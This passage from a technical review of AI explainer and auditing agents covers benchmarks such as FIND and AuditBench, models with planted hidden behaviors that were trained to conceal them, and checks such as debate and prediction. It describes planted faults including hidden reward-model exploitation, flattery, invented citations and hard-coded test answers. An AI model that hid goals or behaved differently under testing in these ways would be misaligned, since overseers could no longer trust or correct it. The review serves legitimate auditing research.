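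The `randomNum` investigation has a milder case. When the agent changed `min` to `offset`, it removed a misleading name and also added a word that describes what the parameter does. Changing `min` to `b` would have been a cleaner test of whether `max` alone causes the error.

Some experiments can't refute the hypothesis they are meant to test. In the model that computes the fraction of x's, an attention head averages the marks on all the letters so far. One agent wrongly wrote that the head attends mainly to the x's. Ablating the head to check that the output gets worse couldn't reveal this mistake, because removing the head would ruin the fraction in either case. An agent can spot such an experiment before running it by writing down what each candidate predicts and checking whether the leading hypothesis and its rivals predict the same result.

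*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) measured how often models choose such tests, using a task the psychologist Peter Wason gave people in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries only 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will learn that both fit, even if the real rule is "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake.

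The models mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, tried only about two triples that didn't fit its guess for every three that did. Models that tried more triples that didn't fit their guess found the rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then prompted the models to consider opposites or to track a second rule covering the triples that don't fit the first. Among models that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent. These models are now old, but the prompts are easy to try on newer ones.

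Tests that fit the current guess can still be useful, because one of them will eventually get a "no" if the real rule is narrower than the guess. In the randomNum case, the agent needed both tests that fit its guess and tests that didn't. If names that suggest bounds cause the error, "upper" and "lower" should have produced it, and "multiplier" and "offset" should not have. Either pair could have contradicted the hypothesis.

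An agent may also stop too early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, attempted 31 of HyVE's tasks without prescribed steps. It changed the model's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task statements were still correct as often as HyVE's, so the final answer doesn't show whether an agent tested anything. Signs of early stopping in the record of experiments include a very short list, small samples, or no refuted rival explanations. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tries to prevent early stopping by instructing its agent to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. HyVE's limit of three hypotheses has the opposite risk, because HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation if none of them passes.

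The first evidence an agent sees can also influence the conclusion it settles on. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching documents. When the first search result supported a wrong answer, nearly all the models tested became more likely to adopt that answer. A developer who already favors one explanation should probably not mention it when asking an agent to investigate.

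Joint causes are harder to notice because each one can look like the whole explanation. In the randomNum case, changing only min lowered the error rate by 80 points, and changing only max lowered it by 70. An agent that tried only one of these edits would have blamed a single name. The sign of joint causes is that their separate effects add up to more than the original error rate, as they do here (150 points against 87 percent). To find joint causes, the agent has to test the suspected causes both separately and together.

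When components back each other up, their separate effects add up to less than their combined effect. In Llama's addition circuit, three attention heads can carry the number C to the end of the prompt. Removing only the main one lowers accuracy by 25 points, and removing only the second lowers it by 2. Removing only the third has no visible effect, so anyone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that it does nothing. But removing all three lowers accuracy by 88 points, from 100 to 12 percent.

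When one component is ablated, others can compensate by changing what they do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this in several models on ordinary text, although the compensation was noisy and incomplete. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

HyVE, running on Claude, did find the third head's role. It saw that the head attends mostly to C and first proposed that it was a main carrier of that number. When removing the head had no effect, HyVE rejected this idea and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed all three heads together, and accuracy fell sharply. Ten components can form 120 groups of three, and the observation about C gave the agent a reason to try this one.

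## Scoring explainers on cases with a known answer

An explainer agent can run good experiments and still reach a wrong conclusion, and in most investigations nobody knows the right answer. Researchers also test explainers on cases where they do know it. They write a function and hide it from the explainer, train a behavior into a model, or pick a circuit with a published explanation. Researchers know exactly what their own function does, but it is much simpler than a language model. A planted behavior belongs to a real language model, though the training that put it there may be unusual. Nobody planned the circuit, but its published explanation may be wrong, and the explainer may have read it.

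### Hidden functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on more than 2,000 hidden functions. The model chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the rule. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". Others apply formulas to numbers, rearrange letters, or give high scores to words connected with a topic such as road transport.

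The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed an exception that applied to a small range of inputs. It made a more basic mistake on one function that fell from 9.7 to 0.7, almost entirely between inputs of 3 and 8. GPT-4 evaluated the function at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop lies between −6 and 0. The much newer agents that Tan and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

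The success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. For the functions that change text, GPT-4 wrote both a program and a description in words. A program counted as correct only if it reproduced the function's outputs exactly, and 23 percent did. To score a description, a judge model used it to pick which of three input-output pairs came from the real function, and it was right 82 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated pairs. Llama-2-70B's descriptions scored 33 percent, the same as guessing, and about 1 percent of its programs were correct.

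The explainer's starting evidence also affected its success. GPT-4 tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. It succeeded on 56 percent of the topic functions, but on 89 percent when the researchers gave it ten starting words, two of them related to the topic. Further experiments did not improve this result. On functions about facts, such as capitals, further experiments raised success from 74 to 92 percent.

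GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but researchers still build their own test cases, including the labeled circuits used to score HyVE. A high score on such cases shows that an explainer can work out a rule when someone has already isolated what needs explaining. But a language model does thousands of things, and a developer may not know which of them needs explaining.

### From human teams to AuditBench

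In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, much like the Claude Haiku 3.5 model in the audit described earlier. Four teams of people who had not been told the answer then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that people can solve such a case, but the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer, and one model is too few to compare tools. Other researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can begin each attempt without knowing the answer, but they still used the same model.

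AuditBench has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. They all play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some behaviors appear only under narrow conditions. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

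Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop, in one of two ways. The milder training had them imitate replies from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger training also used the confessing replies as examples of what to avoid. There are 56 models because each of the 14 behaviors was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways.

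The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After it has written 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses. The run counts as a success if a judge model finds that any guess describes the planted behavior. Each condition has 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

The three most successful tools make the target write something other than an ordinary reply. In text completion, the target continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words the investigator chose. Each tool has a plain version, where the investigator writes every prompt itself, and a batch version, where a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.

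| Investigator's tools | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat and the plain version of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat with the target's activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

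Text completion leads because of its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on those with the milder concealment training and 82.6 percent on those with the stronger. Each of the four kinds of training accounts for a quarter of the models, so the overall rate of 58.0 percent implies an average of about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's fault will tend to write similar ones when it continues raw text. The tool may therefore be recovering the training documents, which would not exist for a behavior that arose by accident.

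The investigator did worst on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger concealment training, succeeding in 22.2 percent of runs across all conditions. On these models, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best one added 2.1 points. Tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 points on models with the stronger kind. Testing on only the easiest quarter of the benchmark would have led a developer to the wrong conclusion about most of these tools.

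A tool can make a very large difference on a single behavior. One model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. It found the behavior in 8 runs with labels from a sparse autoencoder, which mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. With the batch versions of prefilling and text completion, it succeeded in 15 runs each, without access to activations.

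### Why useful evidence did not lead to the answer

The tools often produced relevant evidence even in runs that failed. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons. One is that the investigator hardly used some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Among the document-trained models, the batch version reliably reveals certain behaviors, but the investigator found them in only about 15 percent of runs with the plain version. When it could choose the target's opening words, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

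Another reason is that the tools distracted the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's summaries drew it toward ideas such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. When it had read the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often. The summaries helped with one behavior, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But with the summaries, it succeeded on a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

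The third reason is that the investigator saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model writes programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

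Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues, who got good guesses from a description alone, hold nearly the opposite view. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues told the model what the behavior was and asked for its cause. AuditBench tests how well an agent can identify a hidden behavior, which has to happen before anyone can ask for an explanation. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and the best agents available in late 2026 would probably make better use of the same evidence.

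Training a target to have a planted behavior can also give it unintended ones. Sheshadri and colleagues searched the investigator's transcripts for unintended behavior and found that some targets finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3 percent of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was that about 11 percent of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the rate of flagged replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Before the correction, an investigator that reported this behavior would have described the model correctly but received no credit.

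### Whether planting makes a behavior too easy to find

Most planted behaviors come from narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training examples concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark on the model even when it processes unrelated text. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

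trace at token j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then turned this difference into words and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text. When they added the difference to a model that had learned to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced a line about "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results for 33 models and could send each model five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of them. Naming baking, for example, was enough for a model trained on false facts about baking. An agent that saw the traces but sent no prompts reached 82 percent, while the best agent without the traces reached 39 percent with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was harder. The agent with traces and five prompts earned one of the top two grades, out of five,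 for only 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the best agent without traces.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they removed the trace from the activations. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A tool may therefore do well on narrowly trained models by detecting something that most real models don't have.

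One proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated example for every ten, the traces became much weaker. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect across eight pairs of models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. An activation oracle did clearly worse on the mixed model in two pairs, clearly better in two, and about the same in four. The results may differ partly because mixing sometimes made the models in the earlier study learn the false facts less well, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that the models they compared showed the behavior about equally often.

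That adjustment is the main strength of their study. They planted three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and two small base models, for a total of 61 models. Even among models that showed a behavior equally often, the tools' success varied widely with the training method. A method that made one behavior easy to identify could make another hard to identify, and some rankings changed with the base model. In a test on only one behavior, shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

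They also trained 96 student models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a behavior. Using an activation oracle, an investigator identified the behavior 16.3 percent of the time in students of trained models and 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students are harder to interpret because they were not trained on the unnatural text used to plant the behavior in their teachers. Models also tended to be harder to interpret when the researchers had worked the behavior into the base model's original training data. Both results suggest that tests on standard planted behaviors overstate how well tools work. But the base models have only about a billion parameters each, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

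AuditBench varies the training method but doesn't match its models on how often they show their behaviors. Its easy targets may therefore be easier partly because they show their behaviors more often.

Planting a behavior can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded a one-word answer, and some of the models could no longer give any reason for their decision. Their written reasoning on other problems was also easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining with pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage.

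The damage seems to make some tools less effective. The logit lens, a simple tool, converts activations from the middle of a model directly into words. After retraining, it improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had also improved most. Across 19 of the models built by Szablewski and colleagues, its success also correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). These are only correlations, but they suggest that planting can lower a tool's score by damaging the model, as well as raise it by leaving traces of narrow training.

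### Published findings as the answer key

Testing explainers on circuits that researchers have found in ordinary models avoids the problems of planting. Haklay and colleagues used six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. In the best-known analysis, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The full circuit for this task in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues used 18 of them, in six groups that the original researchers had defined by function.

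Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each component in several rounds, making about 14 tool calls per component, and wrote a description. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones for that circuit. Overall, the Claude agent did no better than a single call to the same model with a fixed set of results. The agent often ran sensible experiments, such as trying sentences about a company and a client to see whether a head responded only to people, but a score based on the final description doesn't measure the quality of those experiments.

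The matching rule is also lenient. A circuit has two to seven published descriptions, and GPT-5 has to choose one of them. The task about comparing years has only two, one for all the attention heads and one for all the MLP layers. If an explainer's description reflected the type of component, GPT-5 could match it correctly there even if it contained nothing accurate about what the component does.

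Some of the published labels are doubtful. One head in the small model Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token" head, which means it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost a point.

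A larger group of labels has the same problem. In a task about objects in boxes, the original study describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to that object in more than half of 500 examples, and one did so in just 2 percent. The label may still be fair for the group as a whole, since a head can contribute without attending most to the right word, but it is too imprecise to use as an answer key for individual heads.

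The explainer may also already know the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it named at least 16 of those 18 heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and its descriptions mostly avoided the published terms, so someone reading the transcripts could easily have missed that it knew the circuit. For the boxes task, Claude said it did not know the circuit, but it guessed a sequence of steps close to the published one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* leaves the Mary and John task out of its benchmark because models may already know the answer.

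To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled each tool's results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy stayed nearly the same up to an α of about 0.7 and then fell sharply once most of the evidence was noise, both for the agent and for the single call. Memory therefore can't explain the whole score, because the noise should have made little difference if Claude were only reciting what it had read.

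The steady accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret. If a head's real output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, then at α = 0.7 "Mary" keeps at least 0.27 and some random word gets about 0.63. A model that can see the sentence can easily tell which of the two words belongs there. Claude might therefore have recovered the real result from the noisy one, or it might have relied on memory. Giving the heads false layer and head numbers while leaving the real evidence intact would test this more directly.

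### What a sound benchmark needs

Benchmark builders can fix many of these faults. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting the same behavior in several ways, including by training a model to imitate another, and matching how often the resulting models show it. Builders should also measure the behavior on prompts without its trigger, as Wang and colleagues do, because a model meant to flatter only one kind of user may have learned to flatter everyone. They should also compare the trained model with its base model to check for lost abilities and odd habits. If the training has done damage, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the two models, which weakens the planted behavior somewhat but restores much of the model's other behavior.

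To test whether AI systems can explain another model's behavior, an answer key should contain the cause of that behavior. Wang and colleagues come close to providing this with medical models that have a planted bias. One model tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and matched questions without that detail show whether the patient's sex is responsible. A benchmark could give an explainer one such diagnosis and ask for the reason. The right answer would be a fact about the prompt that anyone could confirm by editing the prompt, and that no explainer could have read in a published paper.

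A benchmark should report what an explainer scores without any evidence. On AuditBench, a fixed list of ten guesses that happened to cover 5 of the 14 behaviors would succeed 35.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the investigator did with chat alone. Such a list is plausible because flattery, invented citations and agreeing with mistaken users are well-known faults of chatbots. The investigator clearly did more than guess common faults, because it found the unusual animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs. But the overall percentage doesn't show how much of its success came from investigating.

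Allowing ten guesses also hides how well the investigator ranks them. The first guess alone would score 35.5 percent if the right guess always came first in the successful runs, but only about 3.6 percent if it were equally likely to be in any of the ten places. The instructions encourage the investigator to submit close to ten guesses, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong ones. Reporting success rates for the first guess, the first three and all ten would distinguish an agent that can identify the answer from one that lists many possibilities.

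A developer doesn't have a judge model that has been given the answer, so even after a successful run they must still find out which of up to ten descriptions is right. A failed run produces a similar-looking list in which every description is wrong, and nearly two in three runs with chat alone failed.

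## Checking explanations that no human can verify

Even without an answer key, a person can often find out which of an explainer's guesses is right by editing the prompt and reading the new replies. This becomes impractical when there are too many explanations to check. CHIVE investigated the small model Qwen3-8B 28,330 times to produce training data, and at twenty minutes per report, one person would need nearly five years of full-time work to read them all. Human checking can also fail because the mechanism is too complex, as when dozens of components each contribute a little, or because nobody can design a clean edit.

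A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is an example of the last problem. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and a tool that reads activations finds signs that the model suspected a test. To learn whether the suspicion caused the good behavior, a developer would have to remove the suspicion and change nothing else. But rewriting the prompt to look less like a test also changes the names in it, its length and what is at stake, and the model may be reacting to any of these. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used interpretability tools on such questions in its safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that it hedged most of the examples.

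Developers can still check these explanations indirectly by replacing the question "Is this explanation true?" with one that somebody can answer. Each check relies on an assumption that links the two questions, and fails if that assumption is false.

### Predicting what the model does next

Someone who has read a true explanation should be better at predicting the target model than someone who hasn't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models' explanations of their own answers. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Five observer models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar patients come from the same real dataset and differ from the original in at most two features, so the observers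 don't have to deal with bizarre artificial cases. The score is

share of possible improvement = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, observers who improve from 70 to 79 percent have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, which gives a score of 0.3.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. A perfect score is impossible because nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should take this randomness into account. Mayne and colleagues did so for two models by sampling each model's answers repeatedly. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 0.36, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 0.78. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures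 were 0.35 and 0.91. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore comes from the explanations or from how the observers used them.

Some explanations can be badly wrong even when the average score is good. For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of choices in such dilemmas scored only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.43 for explanations of diabetes predictions.

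The check relies on test inputs that separate the true explanation from its rivals. If every test prompt in Russian-sounding English also mentioned vodka, the vodka theory would predict the Russian replies perfectly, even if it were false. A model's suspicion that it is being tested causes another problem, because researchers can score predictions only on inputs they give the model themselves, and the model may suspect that those are tests too.

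Results on medical records and moral dilemmas may also generalize poorly to surprising behavior. When Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain the behaviors CHIVE had found, the explanations did not help observers predict the effects of edits. Models also do badly when they have to propose the edit themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models asked for a change that would reverse their answer tend to give one so large that it is uninformative. When they aim for a small change, it often fails to reverse the answer.

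### Swapping parts of the model

Researchers can also measure something in the target model that should follow from the explanation, as they do when they recreate an activation from its description. Haklay and colleagues propose such a measure for circuits. Their agent describes each attention head and groups the heads that seem to do the same job. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

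An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it looks at, and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after:

distance between two heads = ½ × (change in output after swapping where they look + change in output after swapping what they pass on)

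Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The grouping's score is the average over all heads. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score for a grouping means heads are closer to their own group than to any other.

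| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

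The last column is a rank correlation. It would be 1 if groupings with higher swap scores always matched the experts' groupings more closely, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

The measure clearly measures something real, because the experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task. It even gives some support to the experts' grouping on the boxes task, where many heads didn't individually fit their published label. But agreement with the experts is uneven, and on Pythia-160M it is close to zero. On three tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the experts' groups. The agent may have found better groups, or it may have been lucky, since the best of many runs will look good partly by chance. We can't tell which from the measure, and a developer with a new circuit would have no expert grouping to compare against.

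Interchangeable heads don't always share a function. Swapping the weights of two heads that contribute nothing to the task has no effect, so they would look like a perfect match. Conversely, heads in different layers might perform the same function on differently encoded inputs, and swapping them would then break both. The measure also ignores the descriptions, so an agent that sorted every head correctly but described every group wrongly would get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose among several runs of the same agent.

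### Checking a sample by hand

A person who can't read 28,330 reports can read 50. Suppose a reviewer picks 50 at random and finds that 4 are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 8 percent, but a sample this small leaves a wide range. One standard formula for the 95 percent range, where p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96, is

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

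Finding 4 errors in a sample of 50 reports is compatible with an overall error rate of about 3 to 19 percent, or about 900 to 5,300 wrong reports out of 28,330. Finding 16 errors in 200 narrows the range to between 5 and 13 percent. Even finding no errors in 50 would be compatible with an error rate of about 6 percent.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they notice only half of the errors, the true rate in the first example lies between about 6 and 38 percent, and a larger sample won't correct for the errors they miss. Researchers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding explanations known to be false to the sample, but these planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. To catch a subtle error, such as the hasty dismissal of reluctance in the `randomNum` report, a reviewer has to compare the conclusion with the measurements.

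People may also be too easily persuaded. Researchers study this with consultancy, in which an expert argues for one answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to accept it. In most versions the expert has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often when stronger models played the expert, and their accuracy fell as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges made many of their errors because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. An explainer's report is structured much like a consultancy, so a reviewer should get the raw experiments along with the conclusions.

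### Asking several explainers

An explanation seems more likely to be true if three explainers reach it separately, but how much more likely depends on whether their errors are related. If each were wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Language models learn from similar text, so their errors are closely related, and all three would be wrong together more often than that.

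*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. We can work out what this costs. If n forecasters have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, then

variance of the average error = variance of one forecaster's error × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

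Averaging the forecasts of three forecasters with independent errors would cut the variance of the error by 67 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts cuts it by about 15 percent, and averaging an unlimited number would cut it by only 23 percent.

Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The shared errors often came from an attractive wrong option. The vodka theory is also attractive and wrong, so several explainers could easily agree on it.

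Using stronger models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same company. Asking different models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that few people would know exactly. Across four datasets, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain much of this similarity, since removing the suspect questions made little difference.

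Agreement between explainers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, but when two explanations are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. A reviewer with time for only 50 reports could choose some of them from cases where the explainers disagree. The rest should be random, because errors that all the explainers share don't produce disagreements.

### Letting explainers argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The method relies on the opponent to find the flawed step in a false argument, because a judge who can't evaluate a long argument may still be able to settle one small disputed step. For example, one model might argue that reluctance played no part in the `randomNum` error,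 and its opponent could point to the effect of asking for bugs.

Some theory supports this hope. A judge working alone can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof, such as a completed puzzle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a debate with enough rounds could, in principle, let the same judge confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This very large class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The guarantee applies to ideal debaters and precisely defined questions, but few questions about a model's behavior are defined that precisely.

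Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Earlier studies found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. This comparison may be too favorable to debate, since the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time and a real explainer may be wrong much less often. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes a better comparison by also recording what judges believed before the debate. Human judges improved. Model judges were less consistent. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. Chance could explain the fall, but a developer who replaces human judges with a model shouldn't assume that debate will make the model more accurate.

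*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Debate also fails if both debaters make the same mistake. If neither has thought of malformed training data, the judge will choose between two wrong explanations of the Russian replies. In the hardest cases, the debate may come down to a step that nobody can settle by arguing. Two models could spend many rounds on whether a suspicion changed the target's behavior, but the judge would still need an experiment to decide between them.

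### Training on answers that can be checked

All the checks so far examine explanations individually or in groups. A developer could instead train an explainer on questions with known answers until it is reliable, then trust it on questions whose answers are unknown. This assumes the skill carries over. *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024) suggested an early test of this assumption, in which researchers train a model on one kind of explanation they can check and see whether other kinds improve too.

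Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's thousands of measured edits to run a larger test. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a certain edit would change its behavior, and trained it to answer correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude Opus 4.6, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run itself. The second case is closer to what developers of the strongest models face, since they have no stronger model to investigate theirs.

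Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones built from Petri's transcripts, which were unlike the training prompts. Their AUC came within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. The researchers then tried a different task, in which a hint in the prompt may have influenced the model's answer. In one version, a user asks for a moral judgment of someone's conduct and adds their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often each model said yes when the hint had mattered and how often it said yes when the hint hadn't.

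| | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral judgments | 100% and 100% | 82% and 9% | 67% and 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% and 99% | 83% and 53% | 75% and 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral judgments | 0% and 0% | 11% and 0% | 32% and 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 19% and 1% | 45% and 1% | 62% and 3% |

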